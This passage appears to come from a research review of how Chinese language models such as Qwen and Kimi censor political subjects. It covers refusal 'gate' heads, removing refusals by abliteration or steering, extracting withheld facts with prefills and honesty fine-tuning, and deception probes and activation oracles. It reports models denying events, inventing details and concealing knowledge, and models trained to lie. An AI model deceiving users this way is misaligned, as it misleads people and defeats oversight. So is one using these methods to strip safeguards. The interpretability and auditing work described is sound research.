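where d is the average vector for a set of refusal tokens minus the vector for the first meaningful word of the control's answer. With d = (1, −1), a head that adds (0.5, 0.2) to the sensitive prompt and (0.1, 0.3) to the control contributes 0.3 − (−0.2) = 0.5 towards refusal.

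Thirteen of the 20 largest contributors were in layers 22 and 23. Head 17 in layer 17, which Frank eventually singled out, ranked below 150th. The ranking was noisy. When Frank resampled the 24 prompt pairs used at this stage, the new top ten typically shared about eight heads with the original top ten.

Next, Frank altered the political direction inside one head at a time:

z′ = z − 5(z·q)q

Here z is the head's activation and q is the political direction translated into the head's coordinates. As in Frank's earlier sweeps, a factor this large reverses the direction instead of removing it, and Frank no longer calls this step ablation in the revised paper. To measure the effect, Frank had the model write a short answer to the control question and calculated how likely the model was to produce the same text after the sensitive question. Altering head 7 in layer 22 had the largest effect, making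 each token of that text about 15 percent more likely on average. Head 17 in layer 17 had the sixth-largest effect.

The ten highest-ranked heads then went through a swapping test, which Frank calls activation interchange. Frank ran both prompts of a pair and replaced one head's activations in one run with those from the other. Let L be the average improbability of the control's answer per token (minus the logarithm of its probability). The test gives two scores:

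necessity = [L(sensitive) − L(sensitive, with the control's activations)] / [L(sensitive) − L(control)]

sufficiency = [L(control, with the sensitive prompt's activations) − L(control)] / [L(sensitive) − L(control)]

A head that accounted for the whole gap in L between the prompts would score 100 percent on both necessity and sufficiency. Head 17 in layer 17 had the best combined result, with a necessity of 1.1 percent and a sufficiency of 0.3 percent. If L were 4 after the sensitive question and 2 after the control, the swaps would lower the 4 to 3.978 and raise the 2 to 2.006.

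In the last test, a knockout, Frank set head 17's output to zero and remeasured the direct contributions of six heads in layers 22 and 23. Five contributions fell by 5 to 26 percent, and the sixth rose by 10 percent. In a smaller check on 20 prompt pairs, knocking out head 17 weakened the later heads by 10.5 percent on average. Knocking out ten random heads at similar depths, one at a time, weakened them by 3.9 percent on average and by at most 7.7 percent.

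Frank calls head 17 a gate and the later heads amplifiers, and both their attention weights and the order of the layers fit that account. The gate attends mostly to the sensitive word on sensitive prompts and to punctuation on control prompts, while the amplifiers attend to formatting and position. The signal for a sensitive subject forms in layers 15 and 16, just before the gate. When the intermediate activations are converted into word scores, refusal words first appear at layer 24.

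Frank applied the same four tests to two American models, mainly using requests for harmful help.

| Model | Developer | Gate | Necessity | Later heads weakened by its knockout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Alibaba | layer 17, head 17 | 1.1% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | Microsoft | layer 13, head 7 | 3.4% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Google | layer 13, head 2 | 8.4% | 2 of 3 |

The first version of the paper reported Gemma's result as three of five heads. Two of those five are in layers 8 and 12, before the gate, so knocking out the gate cannot affect them, and the revised version no longer counts them. The results from American models suggest that a gate, if it exists, is an ordinary part of how models refuse. Finding one in a Chinese model would therefore be evidence of censorship only if it responded to political subjects in particular.

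### What the swapping test measures

Head 17's effect in Qwen is tiny but probably not due to chance. Frank randomly flipped the signs of the results for each prompt pair 10,000 times, and none of the ten heads matched head 17's original combined score in any of these trials. But Frank swapped only ten of the 1,152 heads, so a stronger trigger could exist among the other 1,142, which include head 3 in layer 31, the largest direct contributor at the output.

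A bigger problem is that the test does not isolate refusal. The control's answer is about the Berlin Wall, so any swap that makes Qwen more likely to write about Berlin when asked about Tiananmen counts as evidence of a gate. A head that only passed on the question's subject would score positively, and it would also attend to the word "Tiananmen". The same flaw could make the gate look weaker than it is. If most of the gap between the prompts comes from their different subjects, 1.1 percent of the whole gap could be a much larger share of the part due to refusal.

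Qwen also refuses few of these 120 prompts, as Frank's steering test showed, and the judge models classed 84 of its unaltered answers as factual. Two people who read the answers from a later run counted more refusals, 22 and 44. Even by the higher count, nearly two-thirds of the pairs involve no refusal for a gate to trigger. A better test would repeat the swaps on the Tiananmen prompts alone and measure the probability of a refusal directly.

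Frank also ran the first three tests on nine more models, with up to 72 billion parameters, and found a candidate gate in each. The procedure picks the highest-scoring head whatever its score, so it will nearly always produce a candidate. In Mistral-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-72B, the chosen head is in the last layer, so there are no later heads for it to trigger. The candidate in Llama-3.2-3B moved from layer 13 to layer 27 when Frank increased the number of prompts from 16 to 120.

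Besides attention heads, the small neural networks that follow attention in each layer contribute to refusal. They supplied about 23 percent of the direct contribution across the 120 prompts, and about 61 percent on prompts about a single subject. When Frank swapped the activations of whole networks, using a different internal measure, the strongest had average effects of 5.2 to 8.7, compared with about 2 for head 17. The larger effects are unsurprising because a network is far larger than a head, but an auditor who examined only heads would miss much of the computation.

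### Do the answers change?

Frank checked whether altering heads in Phi-4-mini changed what the model wrote. Two readers who did not know which heads had been altered labelled 198 answers to harmful requests and agreed on 194.

| Heads altered | Refusals |
|---|---|
| None | 33 of 33 |
| The gate alone | 32 of 33 |
| Five heads in layer 13 | 30 of 33 |
| Seven heads in layer 16 | 30 of 33 |
| Ten heads across several layers | 8 of 33 |
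| An older selection of 26 heads | 14 of 33 |

Altering the gate alone made almost no difference, although with 33 answers Frank cannot rule out a drop of up to 15 percentage points. Altering ten heads across several layers removed most refusals. Frank did not compare this with altering ten random heads, but altering the larger group of 26 had a smaller effect, so the result probably depends on which heads were altered, not just on how many.

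The internal measurements predicted these answers poorly. Across 96 altered answers, changes in the political or safety signal correlated with changes in refusal at 0.43, but the correlation fell to −0.09, close to zero, once Frank accounted for which group of heads had been altered. Gemma's gate had the highest necessity of any model, yet altering all the selected groups of heads together reduced Gemma's refusals only from 30 out of 30 to 29. Frank reports no equivalent test for Qwen3-8B's gate, so the evidence that the gate affects answers is weakest for the political case.

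### When recognition comes too late

Frank also disguised the wording of sensitive questions so that the models had to work out the meaning. In Qwen, Phi and Gemma, the signal that normally reaches the gate fell sharply, and the models mostly treated the text as a puzzle instead of refusing. In Phi, part of the signal reappeared in layers after the gate. Frank first concluded that the model had understood the request too late for the gate to act, but the revised paper leaves this open because the later signal could come from solving the puzzle rather than understanding the subject.

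A follow-up experiment provides the best evidence that one head can start a refusal. Frank took the gate's activation from the plainly worded version of each request and inserted it while Phi processed the disguised version. Refusals rose from 0 to 58 out of 120, by an automatic count. Phi's gate can apparently trigger many refusals, but other heads probably can too, because Phi still refuses when only the gate is altered. In Qwen, the insertion restored no refusals, even with ten heads at once, but by the same count there were only nine to restore.

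A probe placed only at the gate's layer would have missed the signal that appeared in a later layer of Phi. A model that answers an oddly worded question may also still refuse the plain version.

### Other searches for the components of refusal

*Mixture of Tunable Experts* (2025) reports a clearer effect on political answers, from a different kind of component. Most layers of DeepSeek's R1 contain many small networks called experts, and only a few of them process each token. The researchers asked R1 what had happened at various times and places, such as "in Paris" or "at Berlin Wall". They averaged the experts' activations over the questions R1 refused, subtracted the average for the questions it answered, and switched off the ten experts, out of 14,848, with the largest differences. Refusals on their sensitive test prompts fell by 52 percent, with no loss on a general benchmark. Because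 about half the refusals remained, this result also suggests that a few components have a large influence and that others can take over from them.

García-Ferrero and colleagues found that refusal signals in their largest Qwen3-Next model were concentrated in the deeper layers. This agrees with Frank's finding that the heads contributing most directly to Qwen3-8B's output are in late layers (30 to 35). However, steering whole layers cannot show whether there is an earlier gate.

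Studies of harmful requests also separate recognition from refusal. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) changes one word to make a prompt harmful and finds heads whose attention shifts to that word, as well as separate heads that push towards refusal while the model writes its reply. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examines a multilingual model that recognises harm in its middle layers in every language tested, but refuses more often in some than in others. The change that accompanies a refusal grows in the late layers and is nearly perpendicular to the direction for harm. A similar arrangement could explain why GLM-Z1 refuses questions in Chinese that it answers in English, though nobody has tested that.

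*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) supports Frank's emphasis on attention. In the model it covers, many attention heads push towards refusal on harmful prompts but not on harmless ones, while the feed-forward networks push towards refusal on both. Frank's method would largely miss the feed-forward networks' push because it subtracts the control prompt from the sensitive one.

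There is also evidence that post-training creates the link between recognition and refusal. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, compared OLMo-3 before and after post-training, which was possible because its developer publishes copies from different stages of training. The finished model's refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its closest counterpart before post-training. The cosine similarity between the directions that represent moral content before and after post-training was 0.757. The model had therefore learned to represent morality during pre-training, while most of the refusal direction was new. Nobody has run this comparison on political refusals, which would require a Chinese developer to publish intermediate copies of its model.

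Newer Qwen models are harder to study in this way because they seldom refuse. In a test with 24 prompt pairs, Frank found that the largest direct contribution of any head fell from 0.38 in Qwen3-8B to between 0.05 and 0.15 in the Qwen3.5 models. At most two of the top 20 heads were the same from one generation to the next. Frank's measure compares refusal words with the words of an ordinary answer, so a head that steered Qwen3.5 towards the official line could score close to zero. The drop therefore does not show that Qwen3.5 has less censorship internally.

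*What political censorship looks like inside an LLM's weights (Qwen 3.5)*, a post on vas-blog, examines this newer generation. It was shared on Hacker News in May 2026, where some readers complained that a language model had written it. One reader quoted a sentence in which the model falls into "a different trained template: denial or propaganda". That would match the slanted answers Frank found in Qwen3.5, but a blog post by one pseudonymous person is weak evidence of how the model produces them. Testing the claim would require a measure that compares the official account with an accurate one, rather than refusing with answering, as Frank's does.

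## Whether the model knows the truth it withholds

Finding the part of a network that triggers a refusal does not show whether the model could have answered correctly. Researchers test that by trying to draw out the missing facts and by checking whether the model treats its own false answers as false. Both approaches suggest that Chinese models contain much more information about censored subjects than their usual answers include. But unusual prompts recovered most of those facts without access to activations, and in the main comparison, probes were no better at spotting false answers than the model itself.

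### Concealment, ignorance and false belief

Suppressed knowledge, meaning facts that a model has learned but does not normally state, can be very hard to tell from ignorance. In November 2024 a driver killed 35 people at a sports centre in the Chinese city of Zhuhai, and China executed him on 20 January 2025. *The CCP accidentally made great model organisms*, a post by a group of AI safety researchers, describes their attempts to get these facts from Kimi K2. The model first denied the attack, then gave the wrong month and added a stabbing that never happened. It also insisted that nobody had confirmed an execution, and the researchers gave up, assuming it did not know. Later, when an AI agent supplied the opening words of Kimi's replies, the model gave the exact date of the execution.

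At least four things could lie behind a false or missing answer, and each should leave different evidence:

- **Suppressed knowledge.** The model states the fact consistently in some settings but not when asked directly. Details that are hard to guess, such as an execution date, are the best evidence.
- **Ignorance.** The model never learned the fact. If an auditor forces it to answer, it has to invent the details, so they should vary from one attempt to the next.
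- **A lucky answer.** A model that invents details will sometimes get one right, especially if the fact is easy to guess, such as that the police detained protesters.
- **False belief.** The model learned the official account and represents it as true. It should then repeat that account in every setting and rate it as accurate.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) add the possibility that a model has learned to produce certain words in response to certain prompts without representing them as true or false.

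One way to test whether a model believes a statement is to remove only what pushes it towards the false answer. Under one criterion in *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), a model believes a statement if it contradicts the statement under pressure but very probably asserts it once the pressure is gone. With censorship, the pressure comes from training, so an auditor cannot remove it as cleanly as they could delete a sentence from a prompt. Altering the activations to remove it can also damage the answer, as when ablation made Qwen3-8B write about the wrong historical events.

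Another test is whether the model uses the withheld fact when it isn't asked about it directly. Cooney and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, trained a model to treat its user as a woman but deny knowing the user's gender. When the user asked for a French translation of "I went to the bakery", the model chose the feminine form of the verb. An auditor of a Chinese model could similarly ask why tourism in Beijing collapsed in the summer of 1989.

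Cooney and colleagues point out that such tests are circular, because proving that a model is lying requires some other way to detect the lie. A model that withheld a fact in every setting would appear not to know it.

False answers also mislead an auditor more than refusals do. One of the Kimi investigators, who knew nothing about the Falun Gong movement, questioned a Qwen3 model about it and concluded that it was a small, violent organisation whose members the state had prosecuted for ordinary crimes. Qwen had supported this account with invented court cases. An auditor can get past a refusal by repeating the question until the model answers, but repetition does not show which answer is true.

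### Ninety questions and 1,500 facts

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, published in March 2026, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues measured how much two Qwen3 models withhold. They built their test in three steps:

1. GPT-5.2 wrote 80 questions on each of 12 subjects, including Tiananmen, Xinjiang, Falun Gong, Taiwan and Xi Jinping.
2. Qwen3-32B answered each of the 960 questions five times. GPT-4.1 rated the answers from 0 for false to 100 for correct, with 50 for a refusal. The researchers took the 100 questions with the lowest averages, with a limit on the number from each subject. They used ten to tune their techniques and kept 90 for the test.
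3. GPT-4.1-mini, an American model, answered each of the 90 questions 20 times. GPT-5.2 split the answers into single claims. After merging duplicates, the researchers kept claims that appeared at least three times and that Gemini 3 Flash judged correct. This left more than 1,500 reference facts, or about 17 per question.

Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a smaller model that also accepts images, each answered every question ten times. Gemini 3 Flash first identified the answers that were complete refusals. It gave each of the others an honesty score from 0 to 100, based on accuracy and completeness, and marked each reference fact as mentioned, omitted or contradicted.

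Without any special technique, the average answer from Qwen3-32B mentioned 45 percent of the reference facts and had an honesty score of 43. The smaller Qwen model mentioned 14 percent and scored 17, while GPT-4.1-mini mentioned 82 percent and scored 94. Both Qwen models stated falsehoods more often than they refused. Qwen3-32B contradicted at least one fact in 37 percent of its answers and refused in 6 percent, while the smaller model contradicted at least one fact in 45 percent and refused in 18 percent.

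### What the techniques recovered

Casademunt and colleagues then tried to get more facts out of the same models. Some of their techniques changed only the text the model received. They told it to be truthful, wrote the opening words of its answer, or put 16 unrelated questions with truthful answers before the sensitive question. They also tried plain-text completion, which drops the usual chat format. The model continued a document in which a censored Chinese AI had given an evasive answer and an unbiased AI was about to reply.

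Other techniques required access to the models' weights. The researchers used abliterated versions of the models, steered activations along a truthfulness direction, and fine-tuned the models on examples of honesty.

The table shows the percentage of reference facts that each technique recovered over ten answers. A fact counts as recovered if the model mentioned it more often than it contradicted it.

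| Technique | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 26.5% |
| Instruction to be truthful | 76.1% | 26.9% |
| Opening words supplied | 77.4% | 36.7% |
| Truthful examples in the prompt | 85.9% | 49.7% |
| Plain-text completion | 85.1% | 60.9% |
| Refusal direction removed | 85.7% | 42.5% |
| Steering towards truthfulness | 84.9% | 39.5% |
| Training on honesty examples | 77.3% | 73.2% |

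In Qwen3-32B, the best prompts recovered as much as steering or abliteration. In the smaller model, plain-text completion recovered considerably more than either, but the honesty training produced the largest gain, from 26.5 to 73.2 percent. That training requires access to the weights, but the auditor still reads only the model's answers, not its activations.

In the honesty examples, the user asks whether the model's previous answer, which may be deceptive, was fully honest and unbiased, and the model learns to reply truthfully. The examples were not about the censored subjects, and Qwen3-32B generated the responses, so the extra facts cannot have come from the training examples or from an American model.

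Casademunt and colleagues suggest that these techniques may weaken the models' ability to withhold information instead of making them more honest. Training on ordinary instructions and answers also made the models more truthful, though not when DeepSeek had written the answers. Putting random conversations in the prompt helped too.

The two best prompting techniques also worked on three much larger models. Across ten answers, truthful examples raised the share of facts recovered from DeepSeek-R1-0528 from 26.1 to 92.0 percent. Plain-text completion raised it from 41.3 to 91.7 percent in MiniMax-M2.5 and from 39.5 to 80.5 percent in Qwen3.5-397B. An auditor can therefore find much suppressed knowledge without reading activations, but plain-text completion needs an interface that accepts raw text, which ordinary chat websites do not provide.

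### How many of the recovered facts the models knew

Counting facts over ten answers makes guesses look like knowledge. Suppose that a model guesses a certain fact in one answer out of ten on average and never contradicts it. The chance that it mentions the fact at least once in ten answers is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65,

so the count would credit the model with about 65 percent of such facts. Luck cannot explain the whole effect of the honesty training, because the share of facts in a single answer from the smaller model also rose, from 14 to 52 percent. But a model that has become more willing to criticise China may also guess more often.

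For example, when asked how China had treated Liu Xiaobo's relatives after his Nobel Prize, the steered Qwen3-32B gave the wrong name for his wife and invented a deal for the family's release. Gemini gave the answer an honesty score of only 20, but credited it with nine reference facts and no contradictions. Anyone who knows that Liu was a dissident could guess that his relatives faced surveillance and detention. A good control would be to apply the same techniques to questions about invented events and count the plausible details the models make up.

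The choice of questions also limits the result. Casademunt and colleagues favored questions that Qwen sometimes answers falsely and sometimes truthfully over questions it always refuses. They acknowledge that if they had used questions it always refuses, the untreated models would have scored much worse and abliteration would probably have outperformed the other techniques by a wide margin. The 90 questions therefore cannot show how much Qwen knows about censored subjects in general, or which technique would work best on a subject it never discusses.

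The reference facts measure agreement with an American model. A true fact that GPT-4.1-mini seldom mentions does not count, and if Gemini shares one of GPT-4.1-mini's errors, that error would count against Qwen when Qwen is right. This matters most for plain-text completion, where the model is prompted to write what an unbiased AI would write instead of the Party's version, because it could score well by imitating a Western account that it does not represent as true. Gemini both checked the reference facts and graded the answers, so its mistakes could affect both steps.

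These problems affect the percentages more than the conclusion that the models contain information they leave out of their answers. Kimi's execution date, for example, is hard to explain by guesswork or a change of tone.

### Looking for the facts with a sparse autoencoder

An auditor might hope to read the missing facts from the activations without making the model state them. One tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks each activation h into a sum of simpler parts:

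h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ + b

Each d is a direction the autoencoder learns, each f measures how strongly that direction is present, and b is a constant vector. Training makes the sum match the original activation as closely as possible while keeping nearly all the f values at zero. Researchers call these directions features and label each one by looking at the passages that activate it most. A feature that responds to passages about vineyards, cellars and tasting notes might be labeled "wine".

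Casademunt and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the model's middle layer, using 500 million tokens of web text and conversations. The autoencoder had about 65,000 features, of which around 160 were active for a typical token. When choosing labels, they left out passages with keywords about sensitive Chinese subjects, because the auditor could otherwise have learned the missing fact from a passage instead of from the model.

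For each question, they looked for features that were unusually active at the start of the model's answer. A feature's score was

(average activation here − usual average) × log(1 / share of tokens on which it is active)

Suppose a feature averages 5 here and 1 elsewhere. If it is active on one token in a thousand, its score is 4 × ln 1000 ≈ 27.6. If it is active on half of all tokens, its score is 4 × ln 2 ≈ 2.8. The formula therefore favours features specific to the question.

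A question about how Falun Gong's followers abroad organise protests activated a feature for distributing leaflets, which those followers often do. An auditor would need to know something about Falun Gong to recognise this as a clue. Most of the other features reflected words already in the text. The researchers found no evidence that the method worked well and left it out of their main comparison, though they did not rule out its working on other models. Activation verbalisers, by contrast, describe activations in whole sentences.

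### Asking the model to grade its own answer

Recovering a fact does not show that the model treats the official answer as false, because its weights could hold both accounts. Casademunt and colleagues therefore compared several ways of sorting the models' untreated answers into truthful and untruthful ones. An answer counted as truthful if its honesty score was above 50 and it mentioned more than half the reference facts without contradicting any. It counted as untruthful if both measures were 50 or lower. They left out mixed cases.

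Each model judged its own answers in two tests. In the grading test, the model was told that another model had written the answer and was asked whether the answer was accurate, unbiased and not evasive. In the confession test, the conversation continued and the model was asked whether it had just said anything inaccurate or biased.

The alternative was a linear probe, trained on 306 pairs of examples unrelated to China. Each pair presented the same statement, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal, once after an instruction to be accurate and once after an instruction to be inaccurate. The probe learned to tell from the activations which instruction the model had received. It then scored the answers about China.

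The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of untruthful answers a method flagged and the share of truthful answers it passed. In the grading test, for example, Qwen3-32B flagged 80.9 percent of its untruthful answers and passed 91.7 percent of its truthful ones, for a balanced accuracy of 86.3 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

| Method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
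| GPT-4.1-mini grades the answer | 91.8% | 96.3% |
| The model grades it as another model's | 86.3% | 83.2% |
| The model is asked to confess | 75.3% | 34.4% |
| Linear probe | 71.3% | 82.7% |

Casademunt and colleagues treat GPT-4.1-mini's result as an upper bound, and Qwen3-32B came within six points of it in the grading test. But the reference facts came from GPT-4.1-mini's own answers, so its high score partly reflects agreement with itself.

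The probe did much worse than grading in the larger model, where it flagged 43 percent of the truthful answers. In the smaller model, the two methods were about equal, but that comparison is imprecise because the model gave so few truthful answers. The published percentages are consistent with a total of only 62.

The probe was also weak. Both statements in a training pair are true, so it may have learned to detect an instruction to deceive instead of a false statement. Its AUC on answers to the ten tuning questions was only about 0.55 in both models, where 0.5 is chance. The choice of instruction also matters. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes and found that the wording of the system prompt accounted for 70.6 percent of the variation in their performance. The poor result in Qwen3-32B is therefore weak evidence of what a better probe could find.

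Grading answers correctly does not prove that the model knows the truth either. The grading question also covered bias and evasion, so Qwen could have flagged an answer because it sounded like a government statement. An auditor could check this by having the model grade false answers written in a neutral style and true ones written in official language. If its verdicts depended on the style, the model would be recognising propaganda without necessarily knowing the facts.

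### When asking fails

The confession test shows how easily questioning a model can fail. Qwen3-VL-8B confessed to errors after 20.5 percent of its untruthful answers and 51.6 percent of its truthful ones, which is worse than guessing, but it graded the same answers well when the researchers attributed them to another model. A developer could train the model to follow the official account when grading too, and questioning would then fail even if the model still contained the facts. A service-side filter could also block the auditor's question before it reached the model.

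Probes might still work in such cases, and newer ones have done much better. In October 2026, Hollinsworth and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI used the same 90 questions to test five Qwen3.5 models and Kimi K3. They had trained four types of probe on about 163,000 conversations, half of which contained a falsehood. Most of the falsehoods contradicted something earlier in the conversation, and they did not train the probes on the censorship questions.

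After each answer, the researchers asked "Did you respond truthfully?" and supplied the reply "Yes". They then replaced "Yes" with "No" and measured how much the probe's score changed. In every model with at least nine billion parameters, all four types of probe had an AUC of 0.98 or more. In the smallest Qwen model, which has two billion parameters, the AUCs ranged from 0.61 to 0.80.

For comparison, Hollinsworth and colleagues measured how much more likely the model was to reply "No" than "Yes". This measure had an AUC of 0.70 to 0.96 in the Qwen models and 1.00 in Kimi K3. In the larger Qwen models, the activations therefore contained information about false answers that the model's own reply did not fully reveal. This is the best support so far for the claim that internal methods find something that questioning misses. But they compared their probes with a form of confession, which had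 worked less well than grading in the earlier study, and not with a model grading the answer as someone else's.

The scores also come from the clearest cases. A judge model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated its confidence that each answer contained a falsehood, and the scores cover only answers rated above 90 or below 10 out of 100. This excluded 81 to 92 percent of each model's answers. The remaining honest answers came from just two questions for one model and at most 22 for any model. If they concerned different subjects from the false answers, a probe could separate the two groups partly by subject.

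A high AUC also doesn't guarantee that a probe will detect false answers reliably in practice, because an auditor has to choose a cut-off score above which an answer counts as false. With a cut-off taken from the training data, two of the more complex probes flagged all of Kimi K3's false answers and none of its honest ones, while the simple linear probes flagged only 17 percent of the false ones.

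### A probe that reacted in Llama but not in Qwen

An earlier experiment seemed to show that a deception probe cannot detect censorship. In *Deception Detection in Chinese LLMs*, Zhuang, Reinthal and Fornasiere trained linear probes on Qwen2.5-72B and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B with pairs of honest and deceptive instructions, then tested each probe on 50 politically sensitive questions about China and 50 control questions.

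| Model | Average score, control | Average score, sensitive | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0019 | 0.0018 | 0.454 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0021 | 0.0040 | 0.714 |

With 50 questions of each kind, chance alone typically moves an AUC by about 0.06, so Qwen's result is no different from guessing, while Llama's is well above it. If the probes detected censorship, one would expect the reverse, since Meta had no evident reason to train Llama to lie about China.

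One explanation is that Qwen does not represent its answers as deceptive. It might represent the official account as true, or have learned to repeat it without representing it as either true or false. The grading results for Qwen3 make this less likely in general, but Qwen3 is a newer generation of models.

The probe may also have been too weak. On a test in which models lied as part of a role-play, it had an AUC of 0.703 in Qwen and 0.786 in Llama, while the Apollo Research study it followed reached about 0.96 in Llama. Zhuang and colleagues attribute the gap in Llama to reading only layer 22 of 80. But Casademunt and colleagues matched the Apollo result in Llama with a probe at the same layer, so the gap probably came from something else in the training or scoring. Layer 22 may still have been too early in Qwen, since Casademunt and colleagues got their best results for Qwen3-32B at layer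 47, about three-quarters of the way through that model.

Even a good probe can miss information that the activations contain. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a case in which one probe failed while another, using the same activations, separated true from false perfectly.

The comparison itself was also flawed, because it separated sensitive questions from controls and not false answers from true ones. A judge model found faulty reasoning, such as propaganda or false balance, in 37.2 percent of Qwen's answers to sensitive questions and 3.2 percent of its answers to controls. Suppose that these were exactly the deceptive answers. A perfect detector would score all of them above the honest ones but could not tell an honest answer about Xinjiang from an honest answer about photosynthesis. Its AUC would then be

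0.5 + (0.372 − 0.032) / 2 = 0.67.

Llama's probe scored higher than that, which suggests it was reacting to something other than lies. Some of the sensitive questions mention genocide or torture, and the probe may have reacted to those words. Zhuang and colleagues plan to score the text token by token to find where Llama's signal appears.

Probes may also have trouble detecting falsehoods that come from training. Cooney and colleagues tested an Apollo-style probe on models instructed to lie and on models trained to lie. Its median balanced accuracy was 85 percent on the instructed models but 52 percent on the trained ones. The accuracy of a probe designed around the question "did you lie?" fell from 81 to 65 percent. Chinese developers also train their models to censor, so a probe that catches a model following an instruction to lie may miss a censored answer.

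### The same words, true or false

Internal evidence matters most when a lie and an honest answer use the same words, as when a model replies "I do not know the answer".

In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) studied such cases using questions about dangerous science. They compared 78 false denials from Llama-3.3-70B with 112 honest ones that had exactly the same wording. Directions derived from the model playing honest and deceptive characters separated the two groups no better than random directions did. Those directions had mostly captured the wording of a denial rather than whether the model knew the answer.

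The researchers then built a direction for knowledge. They had another AI model, Claude Opus, write 60 questions that the audited model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded private details of real places. They supplied the same denial after every question, recorded the activations during the denial, and subtracted the average for the unanswerable questions from the average for the answerable ones. Using the same denial meant that its wording could not produce the difference.

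This direction separated false denials from honest ones in two of four models and narrowly in a third, but failed in the fourth. Differences between the questions could have contributed to this separation, because a program given only their text told the two sets apart 95 percent of the time. With more closely matched questions, that figure fell to 86 percent, and a new direction built from these questions still met all the criteria that Al Zami and colleagues had set in advance.

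An auditor could adapt this method to censorship by comparing well-known events with invented ones and then testing the model's denials about events such as the Zhuhai attack. The invented events would need to sound as politically sensitive as the real ones. Otherwise the direction might again detect the subject of the question instead of the model's knowledge.

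## Translating activations into plain language

A probe scores a property that the auditor chose in advance, so it cannot reveal a subject nobody thought to look for. An activation verbaliser, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words, might reveal one. One kind, the activation oracle, answers an auditor's questions about an activation, while another, the natural language autoencoder, describes the activation without being given a question. Both have uncovered secrets that researchers planted in models. On censored subjects, researchers have tried only oracles, whose answers seemed to come mostly from the oracles' own knowledge rather than from the activations.

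### How an activation oracle learns

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, presented activation oracles in December 2025. An oracle usually starts as a copy of the audited model. Its prompt contains a question and a row of placeholder tokens. At those positions, the researchers add the audited model's activations to the oracle's own, near the start of the network, and the oracle then writes an answer like any other language model. It learns to use the added numbers through three kinds of exercise:

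- **Hidden instructions.** The audited model runs with a system prompt, such as an order to act like a pirate. The oracle has to answer questions about the model's behaviour from its activations alone. Another model, which can read the system prompt, supplies the correct answers.
- **Yes-or-no questions.** The oracle has to say, for example, whether a text expresses a positive sentiment.
- **Neighbouring text.** The oracle receives the activation for one token and has to write the words before or after it. Nobody needs to label this data, and it makes up about 600,000 of the roughly one million training examples.

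In one of Anthropic's tests, a model had learned to hint at a secret word without stating it. The researchers took the model's activation from just before it replied and asked the oracle, "What is the secret word?" Oracles matched or beat the best earlier methods on three of four auditing tasks, although they had been trained only on the original model, not on the copies with secrets.

An auditor of a Chinese model could ask an oracle whether the model is withholding anything, without first listing topics to check. But the oracle answers only what the auditor asks, and it may draw conclusions that the audited model never drew. Anthropic gives the example of a model that represents several details about a user but has not inferred that the user is Irish. An oracle could infer this from the details.

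### Oracles on censored Qwen models

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (Jakkli et al., 2026) tested the published oracles for Qwen3 models on tasks unlike those they were trained on. The answers were often too vague to be wrong, and the oracles invented details when pressed. When asked to predict the result of a sum before Qwen had written it, an oracle gave the same few numbers, such as 10 and 12, whatever the sum was.

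In another test, the researchers took activations from neutral phrases such as "That means we only need to". Each phrase appeared both in Qwen's reasoning about a complete problem and in its reasoning about a problem that lacked a necessary fact. The oracle gave the same verdict for both members of 53 of the 54 pairs and never identified the missing fact.

Some of the oracles' apparent successes came from what the researchers call text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs the text around an activation and paraphrases it. Oracles can do this because most of their training consists of predicting nearby words. Auditors already have the surrounding text, so they learn nothing new about the model from the paraphrase.

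An oracle is itself a language model, so it can answer from knowledge in its own weights, and Jakkli and colleagues found that it mostly did so on censored topics. They used three prompts, about the persecution of Falun Gong, Tiananmen Square in 1989 and the detention camps in Xinjiang. The oracle always distinguished these from ordinary prompts, but a short list of keywords could do the same. An unmodified copy of Qwen that read the conversation but had no access to activations did about as well on most questions and gave more detail on Falun Gong and Xinjiang. When given no activations, the oracle revealed censored information more readily than before, apparently because training it to answer so many questions had loosened its own censorship.

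Three prompts are too few to show that oracles can never read a censored fact from an activation, but they do show how hard it would be to prove that one had. Suppose a model answers a question about June 1989 by writing that the government restored order. The auditor gives an oracle the activation at "1989", asks what the model left out, and gets the reply that soldiers shot protesters. The activation may contain the shooting, or it may contain only "Tiananmen, Beijing, 1989", from which any model trained on the history could supply the rest. The auditor's question also implies that something is missing. The auditor could therefore get the same reply even if the audited model had never learned about the killings.

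*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) measured this problem on uncontroversial facts, such as a country's currency. A verbaliser trained much like an oracle read activations from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and answered 64 percent of the questions correctly on average, the same as a plain copy of Llama that saw only the text. For a model from the French company Mistral, the plain copy scored 68 percent and the verbaliser 61. In another experiment, the verbaliser had learned facts that the audited model had not, and it fabricated answers from its own knowledge.

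The problem is less serious when the oracle is a copy of the audited model, as the Qwen oracles were. Its information about Tiananmen probably came from that model, so its answer is evidence that the audited model's weights contain the facts too. An answer from an oracle built from a different company's model would not be evidence about the weights. But fine-tuning Qwen on honesty examples had already provided the same evidence without reading any activations, and the oracle's answer still does not show whether the model was representing the shooting while it wrote the official account.

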